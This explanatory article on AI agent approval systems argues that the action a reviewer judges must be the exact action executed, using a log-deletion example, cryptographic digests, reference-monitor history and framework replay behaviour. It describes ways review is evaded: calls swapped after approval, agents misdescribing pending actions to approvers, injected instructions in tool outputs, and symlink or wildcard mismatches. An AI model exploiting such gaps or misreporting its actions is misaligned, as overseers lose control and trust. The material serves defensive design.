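# Canonical and fully specified AI actions: why what is reviewed must be what is executed

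## What a safety review of an AI action looks at

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs it can use to delete files, send messages, pay bills or run commands. Many agents first propose an action, which a rule, a second model or a person reviews before a program carries it out. A *fully specified* action leaves nothing for a later program to fill in. A *canonical* action has a single agreed written form, so two descriptions of the same action are identical. Both properties matter because an approval is worth little if the program runs something other than what the reviewer judged.

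A *candidate action* is an action that the agent has proposed but that has not yet run. The *reviewer* is whatever allows or refuses it, and the *executor* is the component that carries it out. The *reviewed artefact* is the exact object the reviewer judged, which may be a command, a form or only a sentence describing the action. The *executed artefact* is the exact object the executor ran, and the *effect* is the resulting change in the world.

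### An example: deleting last month's logs

Suppose that a user runs a small web service and asks an agent, in October 2026, to delete last month's logs. The service lives in the folder `/srv/app` and writes its log files to `/srv/app/logs`. The owner has set a rule that forbids the agent to delete anything outside that log folder. The agent responds with this request:

```
{ "id": "call_17",
  "name": "shell",
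  "input": { "command": "rm logs/2026-09-*" } }
```

The Unix command `rm` deletes files. The asterisk is a wildcard that stands for any run of characters, so the pattern matches every file in `logs` whose name begins with `2026-09-`. The request is probably harmless, but it does not give any file's complete name or the full location of the `logs` folder. The shell, the program that interprets typed commands, supplies both when the command runs.

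### From the model to the executor

A request of this kind is a *tool call*, a structured record that names a tool and gives its arguments. The model only produces the record. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains for Claude models, other code runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes the identifier at the top of the record as a way to match the result to the call. An altered command could carry the same identifier.

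Where the executor runs depends on the tool. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, a shell or text editor runs in the developer's application, while web search runs on Anthropic's servers and the results come back in the same response. The developer's application therefore controls the executor for the log deletion and can have a reviewer check the action before it runs.

The *runtime* is the program between the model and the executor. It calls the model, receives its tool calls and passes them on. An action passes from one component to another several times before it reaches the executor.

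| Point on the path | Who writes | Who reads | Who can alter the action here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The model | The runtime | Anyone whose text reaches the model, such as the author of a web page that the agent has opened |
| Request for review | The runtime | The reviewer | The runtime, its plug-ins and any filter in front of the reviewer |
| Verdict | The reviewer | The runtime | A reviewer with the power to edit or replace the call |
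| Stored call awaiting execution | The runtime | The executor | Any program that can write to the store or resume the run |
| Execution | The executor | The operating system or a remote service | The shell that interprets the command, and anyone who changes the files in the meantime |

Some of these alterations are part of the design. *ClawGuard* (2026), a security layer for agents, transforms the arguments of each call and then tests the transformed call against its rules. If the rules cannot settle a call, it waits in a queue for the user. This is sound as long as the transformed call is the one that runs. Reviewers can alter actions too. In an experiment with simulated phone tools, *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) froze the agent's proposed calls and let a reviewing model approve them or replace them with one call or one reply to the user.

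A call that needs a person's consent may wait a long time, so the runtime has to store it. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a runtime that pauses, saves the tool name, the proposed arguments and a rationale, and sends the user a request. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) specifies a fuller snapshot and has the runtime resume from it after approval, so the arguments cannot change while the call waits.

Other runtimes allow the stored call to be changed. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited ten agent runtimes and found eight approval mechanisms in which they could measure whether approval kept the action from changing. In four of the eight, even after approval, a program that resumed the run, a plug-in or a stored message history could change what ran. Their own reference design prevents such changes by using a gateway on a separate machine, which receives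 the call, stores it, shows it to the user on a phone and later executes the stored copy. The agent holds only a reference number.

### Rules, models and people as reviewers

A fixed rule is a test that a program applies in the same way every time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks rules that deny an action, then rules that require the user's confirmation, then rules that allow it, and the first match decides. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program enforces these rules rather than the model, so an instruction in the prompt cannot switch them off. Developers can also add hooks, which are small programs that run before the rules. A hook can refuse an action, but the rules that deny actions or require confirmation still apply to any action it approves.

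A deny rule can be as short as `Bash(rm *)`, an example from Anthropic's documentation that blocks any matching deletion command. It would stop the log deletion. The owner's rule is harder to apply because it depends on which location the action affects. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific workflows, has a similar rule. It allows edits inside the user's workflow and data folders but requires consent for writes anywhere else in the home directory, since an unnoticed change to a configuration file could widen the agent's own permissions. To apply such a rule, a program must first work out which location the action's text refers to.

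Some rules are applied to the description of a tool and never examine the particular action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a proxy in which a model labels each tool once, based on its name, description and input format. The user's rules then act on these labels, and the proxy does not inspect the arguments of a call. A file-deletion tool would carry the same label whether the call would delete September's logs or the user's entire home folder.

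A model acting as approver reads the proposal with some of its context and answers allow or block. Products differ in how much context they supply. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a *sandbox*, an environment with limited access to files and the network, and asks for approval when it needs to go outside. OpenAI's *Auto-review* passes that request to a second model with a shortened transcript that includes relevant tool outputs. Claude Code's approver gets only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent's prose is left out because it might persuade the approver to make a bad decision, and tool outputs are left out because they might contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the approver often cannot tell where a value came from. For the log deletion, it would have the user's request and the `rm`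 command, but not the file listing that the agent had consulted.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approver now receives the current state of a code repository before reviewing a command that could discard unsaved work there. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the approver more information: the task, the history, the raw command and a report of the command's effects.

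Human reviewers are also shown very different things, depending on the product. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes some products that ask only "Allow this action?", some that print the raw command, and some that show each changed line of a file. One framework, LangChain, also lets the reviewer edit the arguments before approving.

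People usually approve a prompt whatever it contains. Anthropic puts the approval rate in Claude Code at 97%, and most of those commands were presumably safe. To test how people respond to a dangerous one, the company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the model approver blocked 89% of the same commands. The vendor changed only the text of the prompt, so the dangerous command never ran, and testers who accepted it approved one command while the computer ran another.

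Anthropic sells the product that did better. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and engineers with a stake in the work might do better than they did. The approver has done worse on other material. When Anthropic introduced the feature, it reported that the approver let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and it advised against replacing careful human review with the approver on high-stakes infrastructure.

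Many products combine fixed rules with approval by a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) presents this as a standard pattern in which some rules block dangerous actions, others allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. Claude Code's auto mode adds a model between the rules and the person. It allows read-only tools and edits inside the project, sends all other actions to the model for approval, and asks the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

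Few actions get individual review under this arrangement. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate OpenAI's internal use with a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and had no review. The model approver judged the other 720 and refused seven. The agent then found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Mistakes in the early filters therefore matter a great deal, because neither the model nor the person reviews an action that a rule wrongly passes as harmless.

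### How common approval steps are

A survey by Wang and colleagues found that, as of April 2026, 15 of 21 production agent systems (71%) pause for a person's approval while the agent is running, a figure Kodathala and colleagues also cite. Sixteen let people limit which files, tools or networks the agent can access, and 14 accept written policies. The survey covered widely used products, not a random sample, and drew on public documentation, so it would miss anything a company doesn't disclose. It also counted only mechanisms in which a person takes part.

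*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 68% of deployed agents in its survey run fewer than ten steps before a person has to intervene, and 47% run fewer than five. However, intervention is broader than approval, and includes cases in which no specific action is awaiting approval.

For a growing share of users, another model now normally reviews an agent's actions. This soon made one of the survey's conclusions outdated: Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe. OpenAI released its model approver for Codex that same April, although its documentation still gave a person as the default reviewer. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making its own approver the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps.

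### Digests and signatures

Whoever reviews an action, the system needs a way to check that the action about to run is the one that passed review. Cryptography offers two tools for this.

A *digest* is a short value that a hash function computes from some bytes. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns an input of any length into a 256-bit value, usually written as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same digest. Changing one character, even a space, gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two texts with the same one. A system can therefore record the digest of an action's text at approval, compute it again just before execution, and refuse to proceed if the two differ.

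The comparison covers only bytes, not their meaning. `rm logs/2026-09-*` and `rm ./logs/2026-09-*` delete the same files but have different digests. The first command also keeps the same digest if somebody adds ten more matching files to the folder before it runs, even though it would then delete those files too.

Anyone can compute a digest, so a digest alone does not show who approved the action. A *digital signature* helps show this. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and gives out a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the message to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made from this message with the matching private key, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without that private key.

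In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, the private key is a passkey on the user's phone, and the phone signs a message containing the digest of the action, an approval number and a single-use value. A hijacked agent cannot forge the approval because it does not hold the key, and it cannot transfer the approval to another action because the digest would no longer match. The signature does not prove that the user read or understood anything, since the component that signs does not display what it is signing. Kodathala and colleagues read the ten runtimes' programming interfaces and concluded that none produces a signed approval that an outsider could verify.

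### Five ways for the two artefacts to part

Practitioners have already met mismatches in released products. Kodathala and colleagues cite reports of agents that misdescribed a pending action to the approver, and of an approval in which a symbolic link (a file-system entry that points to another location) led somewhere other than the dialog showed. In the log example, the reviewed and the executed artefact could part in five ways:

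- The action left something open, so the reviewer approved a pattern and the shell chose the files.
- The rule confused two forms of a path, and accepted `/srv/app/logs/../data` as part of the log folder although the two dots lead back out of it.
- Two programs read the same text differently, so the rule tested one deletion and the shell performed another.
- The display was wrong, and the user approved the words "delete September's logs" while the command also named a second folder.
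- Something changed afterwards, for instance because another program replaced the `logs` folder with a link to a different one while the approval was pending.

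## Why the reviewed action must be the executed action

In each of those five cases the reviewer allows one thing and the executor does another. The argument that this defeats review runs as follows:

1. A verdict is about the object that the reviewer inspected.
2. Harm comes from the object that the executor runs.
3. An error or an adversary can make the two objects differ.
4. An "allow" is therefore evidence of a safe execution only if some relation between the two objects carries safety from one to the other.

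A reviewer who approves `rm logs/2026-09-*` has judged only that command. If the shell then deletes the `data` folder, the approval may have been correct, but it did not cover that deletion. The remaining question is what relation between the reviewed action and the executed action would be good enough.

### Why equality always works

The executed action must match the reviewed action exactly, because even a small difference can change what it does. The command `rm -r logs/old` deletes one subfolder. With a space after `logs`, it becomes `rm -r logs /old`, which deletes the whole log folder and a second folder at the top of the file system. Checking only that both actions use the same tool is even weaker, since `rm` can delete anything the agent has permission to delete.

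Let *a* be the reviewed action, *e* the executed action and *S* the set of safe actions. A relation between *a* and *e* preserves safety if, whenever it holds and *a* is in *S*, *e* is in *S* too. People use reviewers because nobody has written down *S* in advance, so the relation must preserve safety whatever *S* turns out to be. Equality meets this requirement. Any relation that can hold between two different actions fails it, because *a* might be the only safe action, in which case *e* would be unsafe.

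The proof assumes no knowledge of *S*. With some knowledge, a looser relation can be sound. For instance, if the spelling of a path never affects safety, `logs` and `./logs` can count as the same. If only the owner's rule about the log folder matters, the executor can test the action against that rule directly instead of relying on an earlier verdict. But somebody has to establish the fact that the looser relation depends on, and a mistake about that fact lets unreviewed actions through.

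If the executed action is identical to the reviewed one, the reviewer's verdict applies to it whether or not that verdict was right. Kodathala and colleagues describe their criterion as necessary but not sufficient, because a person can approve a harmful action that the screen displays accurately.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Even occasional mismatches can spoil the work of a good reviewer. Suppose that a reviewer catches 98% of the harmful actions that it truly inspects. Suppose also that in 10% of harmful actions the reviewed and executed artefacts differ, and that the reviewer never catches any of these. The share of harmful actions that it catches is then

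0.98 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.882, or 88.2%.

A reviewer that catches 98% of the harmful actions it sees would let through 20 out of 1,000. If 100 of those actions were executed in a harmful form the reviewer never saw, 118 would get through, made up of those 100 and 18 of the other 900. Raising the catch rate to 99% would stop only nine more, while halving the number of mismatches would stop 49 more. Even a perfect reviewer would miss the 100 mismatched actions.

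This calculation assumes mismatches occur at random, but an adversary chooses where they occur. An adversary with one reliable way to cause a mismatch can use it for every harmful action, which reduces the catch rate to zero. If 100 out of 100,000 actions are harmful, a mismatch rate of only 0.1% is enough to cover all of them, and the reviewer would still score 98% on a test with properly matched actions.

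In scripted trials, Kodathala and colleagues replaced the call after it had been approved. This worked every time when the approval named only the run or the session, not the particular call. The trials show that the weakness exists, but not how often real attackers exploit it.

### What has to be equal

Two actions on a computer can be the same in several senses. They have *identical bytes* if they consist of the same characters in the same order. They have an *identical canonical form* if they convert to the same agreed text, even if they were originally written differently. They have an *identical interpretation* if the reviewer and the executor derive the same operation from what they read, and an *identical effect* if they change the world in the same way.

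The log deletion shows how these come apart. The reviewer has approved `rm logs/2026-09-*` in the folder `/srv/app`, and one of four things goes differently from what the approval assumed:

- **Respelling:** the agent submits `rm ./logs/2026-09-*` instead.
- **Wrong folder:** the approved text runs in `/srv/backup`, which has a `logs` folder of its own.
- **Misreading:** the rule that passed the command took the asterisk for an ordinary character, looked for a file named `2026-09-*`, found none and concluded that the command would delete nothing.
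- **New files:** another program adds ten September files before the command runs.

The table gives the result of each comparison, using a canonical form that contains the full path of the folder but keeps the asterisk.

| Basis of comparison | Respelling | Wrong folder | Misreading | New files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | Different | Same | Same | Same |
| Canonical form | Same | Different | Same | Same |
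| Interpretation | Same | Different | Different | Same |
| Effect | Same | Different | Different | Different |

Only the respelling is harmless, so comparing effects gives the right answer in every column. But nobody can observe the real effect before the action runs. The best substitutes are a prediction and a trial run on a copy.

Interpretations are also hard to compare, because each exists only inside the program that made it. *Tether* (2026), a monitor for agents that work through a command line, watches the requests a command makes to the operating system instead of relying on the command's text. It does this inside a layer that directs changes to a copy of the files, then translates the requests into standard actions such as read, copy and upload.

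Bytes and canonical forms have the advantage that a program can compare them in advance. A canonical form is also more useful the more explicit it is. If the service writes one log a day, the form could list all 30 of September's files by their full paths. The list would have no asterisk to misread and would not include the ten new files. Equal forms would still not guarantee equal effects, since another program could change the contents of a listed file or replace the folder with a link.

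A canonical form can also treat requests as the same when their differences matter. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a design for a checkpoint between agents and their tools, includes a sample trace with three requests to send an email. One has its fields in a different order, and another has an extra space after "ok" in the message and an additional field with no value. All three receive the same digest. The space hardly matters in an email, but on a Unix system a space at the end of a file name makes it the name of a different file. If a system removed such a space from a deletion request before review and then executed the agent's original text, it would delete a file that nobody had approved for deletion. Executing the canonical form avoids this problem.

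### The reference monitor and complete mediation

Computer security had this problem long before AI agents. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, including some who wrote their own programs, to share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) found that existing systems could not withstand a hostile user because their designers had assumed that any violation would be accidental.

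The panel behind the study recommended building systems around a *reference monitor*. Whenever a running program tries to use data, another program or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that user may do. The list distinguishes between kinds of use, such as reading a file and writing to it. Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that implement the monitor:

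- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must run every time, without exception.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

GCOS III, an operating system of the period, met none of them. It suspended its memory checks while carrying out work on a user's behalf. It had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and several penetration exercises had succeeded against it.

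A reference monitor of this kind checks the reference that the machine is about to carry out, not a separate description of it. In an approval step for an agent, the reviewer often receives one message and the executor receives another, perhaps minutes later. If the messages differ, the action that took effect was never reviewed, even though the reviewer ran. This breaks the requirement that the monitor must run every time.

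*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) describes an attack on an operating system with a call that accepted an address only if it pointed into the system's own memory. The attacker first used a different call to make the system save the user's registers in that memory. One register held an instruction to jump back into the attacker's program. The attacker then gave the address of the saved instruction to the call that checked addresses. The system checked only where the address pointed, not what was stored there, so the machine followed the instruction and the attacker's program gained control of the computer.

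In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) called a closely related design principle *complete mediation*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They argued that a system must therefore be able to identify the source of every request reliably. They also advised scepticism about saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. A stored approval is one such remembered result.

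Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles was to refuse access by default, because a mistaken refusal is soon noticed, while access granted by mistake may not be. By that reasoning, an executor should not run an action unless it can confirm that the action matches what was reviewed. Saltzer and Schroeder treated a violation of their principles as a warning that the design needed a closer look, and did not regard the principles as absolute rules.

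The reference monitor also has limits that newer designs share. It enforces its list whether or not the list is sensible. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, depends on nobody being able to modify the monitor or the path from the monitor to the tool. Even if both are intact, a compromised address directory could return the wrong address, and the monitor would accept it because it had followed its lookup rule.

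### Intent and the source of authority

The executed action can match the reviewed one exactly and still not be what the user wanted. While deleting September's logs, the agent might open a text file containing an instruction to delete August's as well. The command `rm logs/2026-08-*` stays within the owner's rule and could reach the executor unchanged, but the user never asked for it. Some researchers consider this the more important problem.

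*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) compares such an agent to a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into misusing its legitimate powers. In its example, a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent has to take the file's identifier, a detail missing from the user's request, from the search results. The same results might also contain a request to send a copy to an attacker, which would extend the user's task. The proposed system lets the agent read both kinds of text but checks the resulting calls against the user's request and the record of earlier authorised steps. Attacks succeeded in at most 0.63% of cases in each of the four main test settings.

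*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that the model's choice of tool is "insufficient evidence of authorization". Its design turns the user's request into a certificate of what the task requires. The certificate can narrow the agent's existing permissions but never widen them. A program checks each tool call and its contents against the certificate.

A value can come from a trusted source and still not be the one the user authorised. For example, an agent might take a colleague's address from the user's own contact list when the user named somebody else. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) tested 50 attacks of this kind in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. A check on the origin of the values let all 50 through. Their own check also compared the values with the user's intent, and it blocked every attack. In a separate test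 with a live model, 110 attacks led the model to propose 17 corrupted calls, and their check blocked all 17.

Other researchers want the check to focus on the action. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes the gap between what agents can do and what they should do as "an authorization problem, not an alignment problem", and argues that agents lack a standard way to enforce permission for each action before it runs. Fatmi deliberately leaves the correctness of the agent's intent out of his design. He wants the same action, under the same policy and in the same state, to always receive the same decision, and he argues that judging intent would undermine this.

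Anderson made a related point in 1972 that an operating system cannot in general determine what a programmer intends from a sequence of actions. Today's systems have more information because the user has usually stated the task in words. A person or program still has to interpret those words, and *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* does not assume that its own system always interprets them correctly.

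Both sides of this dispute over what the reviewer should judge need the reviewed action to be the executed action. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* defines a violation as executing a call that the user's request does not permit. This definition treats the judged call and the executed call as the same, and the threat model assumes that an attacker can neither alter the executor nor bypass the check. If a different call ran, it would not help that the reviewed call matched the user's intent.

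If a system judges an agent's intent from the agent's own account, it is again reviewing a description rather than the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests asking whether any operation is authorised only on the assumption that the model is truthful about its intent, and lists this among the questions that most deployments cannot yet answer satisfactorily.

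The user's intent is also not always the final authority. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) separates permissions from the goal of making an agent do what its user wants, and points out that permissions must sometimes work against that goal. For example, a company might have to keep its logs for a year even if an employee asks an agent to delete them.

### Approving a limit instead of an exact action

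*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues that several tool calls may carry out a single decision by the user, and that a new call needs no new approval if it stays within the scope of that decision. Users could then save their attention for requests that would expand the agent's access. On this view, the executed action can differ from the one the user approved, provided it does no more than the user approved.

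This works well for the log deletion. If the user approves deleting 30 files and the agent deletes them in three batches, skipping review of the second and third batches is harmless. Deleting only 20 would probably be harmless too.

Suppose a user approves moving €500 from a savings account to a current account, and the system carries this out as a withdrawal followed by a deposit. If the withdrawal succeeds and the deposit fails, the user is missing €500, even though the system has done nothing beyond what the user approved. Moving a file by copying it and then deleting the original has the same weakness, because the file is lost if only the deletion runs.

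Limiting an AI to no more than the user approved is therefore safe only if every part of a safe action is also safe on its own. This tends to be true of reading files and of independent deletions, but it is false of any action whose parts compensate for one another.

Requiring the executed action to equal the reviewed one establishes that half a transfer is not the approved transfer, but it cannot stop a system from failing halfway. In *Agenra*, a tool can fail after the monitor has authorised its call. The attempt still counts against the agent's quota, and the system does not undo anything. *Kairos* (2026), a monitor for agents in isolated environments, can hold an effect back and release it later. A system built this way could hold the withdrawal until the deposit was ready. It would have to tell the agent about any refusal, as *Kairos* requires, so that the agent did not continue as if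 the money had moved. The transfer could still fail at the bank after the release.

A user can review a limit on actions instead of one exact action. Kodathala and colleagues allow an approval to cover several actions, but every argument must match what the user approved except where the signed approval explicitly leaves a field open within a bound. The approval also has a maximum number of uses and an expiry time. For instance, a user could allow the agent to delete any of the 30 listed files once each before midnight. The executor must still enforce exactly the limit that the user approved. The user also has to judge everything the limit permits, including whether several permitted actions could together cause a harm that none of them causes alone.

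### Sandboxes as a substitute for review

Reviewing an agent's actions may seem pointless if they can affect only a sealed environment. OpenAI comes close to this position with Codex, although an approver still reviews requests to leave the sandbox.

Complete isolation would prevent useful work. Saltzer and Schroeder define *complete isolation* as a separation that lets neither information nor control pass between compartments, and use it as a starting point for systems that allow limited sharing. Anderson thought that giving each user a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer) could control programs adequately but might restrict data sharing too much for some purposes. An agent that has to delete the service's real logs needs access to the real log folder, and the sandbox then won't stop it from deleting October's logs by mistake.

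A sandbox makes it easier to ensure that nothing escapes review. In *Kairos*, the agent's only connection to the outside is through the monitor, which examines every event in both directions. A monitor that watches only tool calls covers only the actions that the agent declares, and a script started by one of those calls might do something else. At the boundary of a sandbox, the monitor can hold the actual outgoing data, have a reviewer judge it, and release the same data.

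### The price of strictness

The last objection is that strict checks obstruct too much legitimate work. According to *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, tighter restrictions on outside information reduce successful attacks but also make agents worse at open-ended tasks. *Kairos* argues that a monitor that can only allow or refuse must lean towards either allowing harmful actions or refusing legitimate ones, because it can only estimate where information came from and cannot know the user's full intent in advance. Ameur and colleagues found that a stricter check modelled on an existing defence, CaMeL, stopped all 50 of their attacks but also rejected 16 of 50 harmless tasks.

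That result is a serious drawback, but it comes from a strict policy about which actions are acceptable. Requiring the executor to run the reviewed action is a separate requirement and takes much less computing time. In Fatmi's tests on a single workstation, converting an action to canonical form, applying the policy and recording the decision took a median of 2.24 milliseconds. The workload was synthetic, and large systems may be slower, but a person takes far longer to read a prompt.

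Requiring the executed action to match the reviewed one exactly can cause refusals when the agent resubmits an action with a harmless change in spelling. Running a stored copy of the reviewed action avoids this because there is no second version to compare. Stricter approval can still cause refusals when the reviewer hesitates over harmless variations. In one experiment, Kodathala and colleagues found that 16% of harmless near misses were refused, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

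The larger burden falls on users, who already approve nearly every prompt and would see more of them if each small change to a command needed another approval. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* rightly argues for fewer requests. Clear limits work well for frequent actions whose parts are safe on their own, such as reading log files, while exact approval is worth the interruption for payments and irreversible deletions.

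## Filling in everything an action leaves open

A reviewer can approve an exact action only if the action is complete. A user who approves `rm logs/2026-09-*` leaves the choice of files to the shell. *Materialisation* replaces each part an action leaves open with the value the executor will use. If the runtime does this before the review, the reviewer can judge the actual files.

Fixed rules also benefit from fully specified actions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that a check can apply a rule correctly and still fail because it starts from a wrong description of the resources involved. For example, the owner's rule about the log folder needs a full path.

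### What an action can leave open

| Left open | Example | What supplies the value |
|---|---|---|
| Default argument | A deletion tool called without its `recursive` setting | The tool's own code |
| Variable | `rm $LOG_DIR/2026-09-*` | The settings of the running shell |
| Wildcard | `2026-09-*` | The file names in the folder at that moment |
| Relative path | `logs/` | The folder in which the command runs |
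| Link | `logs` as a link to `/mnt/disk2/logs` | The file system |
| Movable name | `log-cleaner:latest` | The server that stores the program's versions |
| Script | `./cleanup.sh` | The contents of the script file |

Some of these gaps are more dangerous than they look. A shell normally replaces an unset variable with nothing, so if nobody has set `LOG_DIR`, the command `rm -r $LOG_DIR/*` becomes `rm -r /*`, which deletes every file the agent has permission to delete.

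Links need particular care because `rm` follows some and not others. If the folder `logs` is a link, `rm logs/2026-09-*` deletes files in the folder it points to. But if one of the log files is itself a link, `rm` deletes only the link and leaves the file it points to. A program that replaced every link with its target could therefore delete a database when `rm` would have removed only a harmless link. Materialisation has to follow the executor's own rules, and the safest way to do that is to use the executor's own code.

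Defaults are easy to forget because they do not appear in the tool call. The canonical form in Fatmi's design includes them and leaves out the agent's explanation for the action. Writing a default into the action also keeps the action the same if a later version of the tool changes that default.

*AIRGuard* (2026), a system that checks an agent's actions as the agent works, converts every tool call into four fields before it applies any rule: the kind of operation, the concrete target, the expected effect, and the text or data that most directly led the agent to propose the action. For the log deletion, a runtime could look up the target in the file system. The last two fields are less certain, because the expected effect is a prediction and the influence of a particular text on a model is hard to establish.

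Materialisation cannot determine what the user meant, and Fatmi says his canonical form does not resolve the ambiguity of an underspecified request. "Last month's logs" might mean the logs the service wrote in September or those it archived that month, and the agent has to choose. However, a complete list gives the user a chance to notice a wrong choice.

### The log deletion as a list of files

To keep the list short, suppose that the service starts a new log file every ten days, so that the folder holds three files for September. The runtime works out the full path of the folder, expands the asterisk and reads each file. The result might look like this, with invented values and shortened digests:

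```
{ "program": "/usr/bin/rm",
  "files": [
    { "path": "/srv/app/logs/2026-09-01.log",
      "bytes": 418204,   "sha256": "7be1...c03a" },
    { "path": "/srv/app/logs/2026-09-11.log",
      "bytes": 397551,   "sha256": "e42d...91f7" },
    { "path": "/srv/app/logs/2026-09-21.log",
      "bytes": 26880914, "sha256": "05ac...6d2e" } ] }
```

The third file is more than sixty times as large as either of the others. It may record a fault or an attack that somebody will want to investigate. The reviewer could not have noticed this from the original command.

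The digests let the executor check that each file still has the contents it had at the time of review. A path alone isn't enough for this, because `rm` deletes files by name and ignores their contents, so the path would also cover a new file that had replaced the old one. The check takes little time for three logs but much longer for a large archive, because the program has to read every byte. It also works badly for a file that is still growing, but September's logs are no longer changing in October.

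The executor then has to use the list. If the runtime shows the user three files but gives the shell the original command, the shell expands the asterisk again and may find a fourth. The runtime should also pass the three paths directly to `rm`, because if it pasted them into a new command line, the shell would interpret any special characters in the file names.

### Running the stored action instead of asking again

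A runtime that has obtained approval must execute the action it stored. If it queries the model again, the new proposal may differ, because language models usually generate text partly at random and new messages or tool results may have reached the model while the approval was pending. A model that first proposed `rm logs/2026-09-*` might now propose `rm -r logs`.

In Fatmi's design, the system stores a waiting action with its digest and never runs the agent again to reconstruct it. A person's approval changes the recorded state, and the system then evaluates the same stored action again before the action can start. If the owner has tightened the rules in the meantime, the system refuses the action despite the approval.

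Storing an action creates a new risk that a program might execute it twice. Fatmi's prototype prevents this by marking each digest as used. In his test, 64 parallel processes submitted the same action a million times, and it never ran twice. The test used one workstation and a product that his own company develops. The mechanism would also block a user who wants to make the same payment twice, unless the policy explicitly allows repetition.

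Agent frameworks differ in what they run again after a pause. LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, divides a program into steps called *nodes*. A developer can pause a node with the function `interrupt`, and LangGraph saves the state until somebody answers. According to LangChain, the node then restarts from its beginning, not from the line at which it paused. This matters if a developer writes one node that does the following:

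1. Ask the model for a command.
2. Pause and show the command to the user.
3. Run the command.

Suppose the user approves `rm logs/2026-09-*`. LangGraph restarts the node, and the first step asks the model again. This time the model proposes `rm -r logs`. The second step no longer pauses, because LangGraph supplies the user's saved answer, and the third step deletes the whole folder. LangGraph matches saved answers to pauses by their order within the node, so the "yes" applies to whatever command reaches that pause.

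LangGraph behaves as documented, and a developer can avoid the problem by giving the first step its own node, so that LangGraph loads the saved proposal. LangChain recommends separating such steps, mainly so that the restart does not repeat changes to outside systems. The advice also applies to nested workflows, where the parent's node restarts too. If an outside system handles the approval, a changed request needs a new job, and the answer that resumes the workflow must not rewrite the old one.

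Some developers find this separation awkward. In the LangChain forum question *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, one team describes nodes whose first part must run exactly once so that a person can verify the work. The team would have to split each node in two, which it calls "ceremony forced by the runtime". It found an internal marker that shows whether a node is resuming, but the marker also changes when LangGraph retries a failed node.

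OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, saves the pending call in an object called `RunState`. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that the run continues from the point of interruption, and its *Guardrails and human review* tells developers to resume the same run from its saved state instead of starting a new turn. The model therefore does not have to propose the call again.

The saved state does not determine which code will carry out the call. When a run resumes, the SDK looks up each agent by name in the developer's current program. A user might approve a call to the `cancelOrder` tool on Monday, and the program might run a new version of that tool on Friday. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the state and sending each pending task to the matching version of the code. OpenAI's *human in the loop*, the guide for the Python toolkit, explains that the model, prompt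 or tool definitions may have changed.

CloudWeGo's *Eino*, the manual for another agent framework, makes the developer responsible for more of this. Eino restores the inputs and data that each node produced, but the developer has to keep the workflow exactly the same and supply all the call options again.

Even an exact replay can act on the wrong thing. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, OpenAI notes that one approval can cover a sequence such as moving the pointer and clicking. The click specifies a position on the screen, so if the page has changed since the approval, it may land on a different button. A fully specified action would have to identify the button as well.

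### Saved plans in Terraform

Engineers who manage large computer systems have dealt with incomplete actions for years. Many use Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for creating and changing servers, databases and other cloud resources. The user describes the desired resources in text files. The command `terraform plan` reads the current state of the resources and lists the changes needed to match the description, and `terraform apply` makes those changes.

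A user can run `terraform apply` with or without a saved plan. Without one, Terraform computes a new plan and carries it out once the user approves it. This works if the user reads the new plan. But if a colleague reviews the output of an earlier `terraform plan` and an automated job then runs `terraform apply` without a saved plan and with the approval prompt disabled, the job carries out a plan that nobody has read. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* calls an unsaved plan "speculative" and warns that other changes made in the meantime can lead to a different final effect.

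When given a saved plan file, Terraform performs the operations saved in it. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform does not prompt for confirmation in this case, because passing it the file counts as approval. Terraform also accepts no further planning options, since these affect only which actions it chooses, and the file already contains those choices. Executing the stored list of log files follows the same principle.

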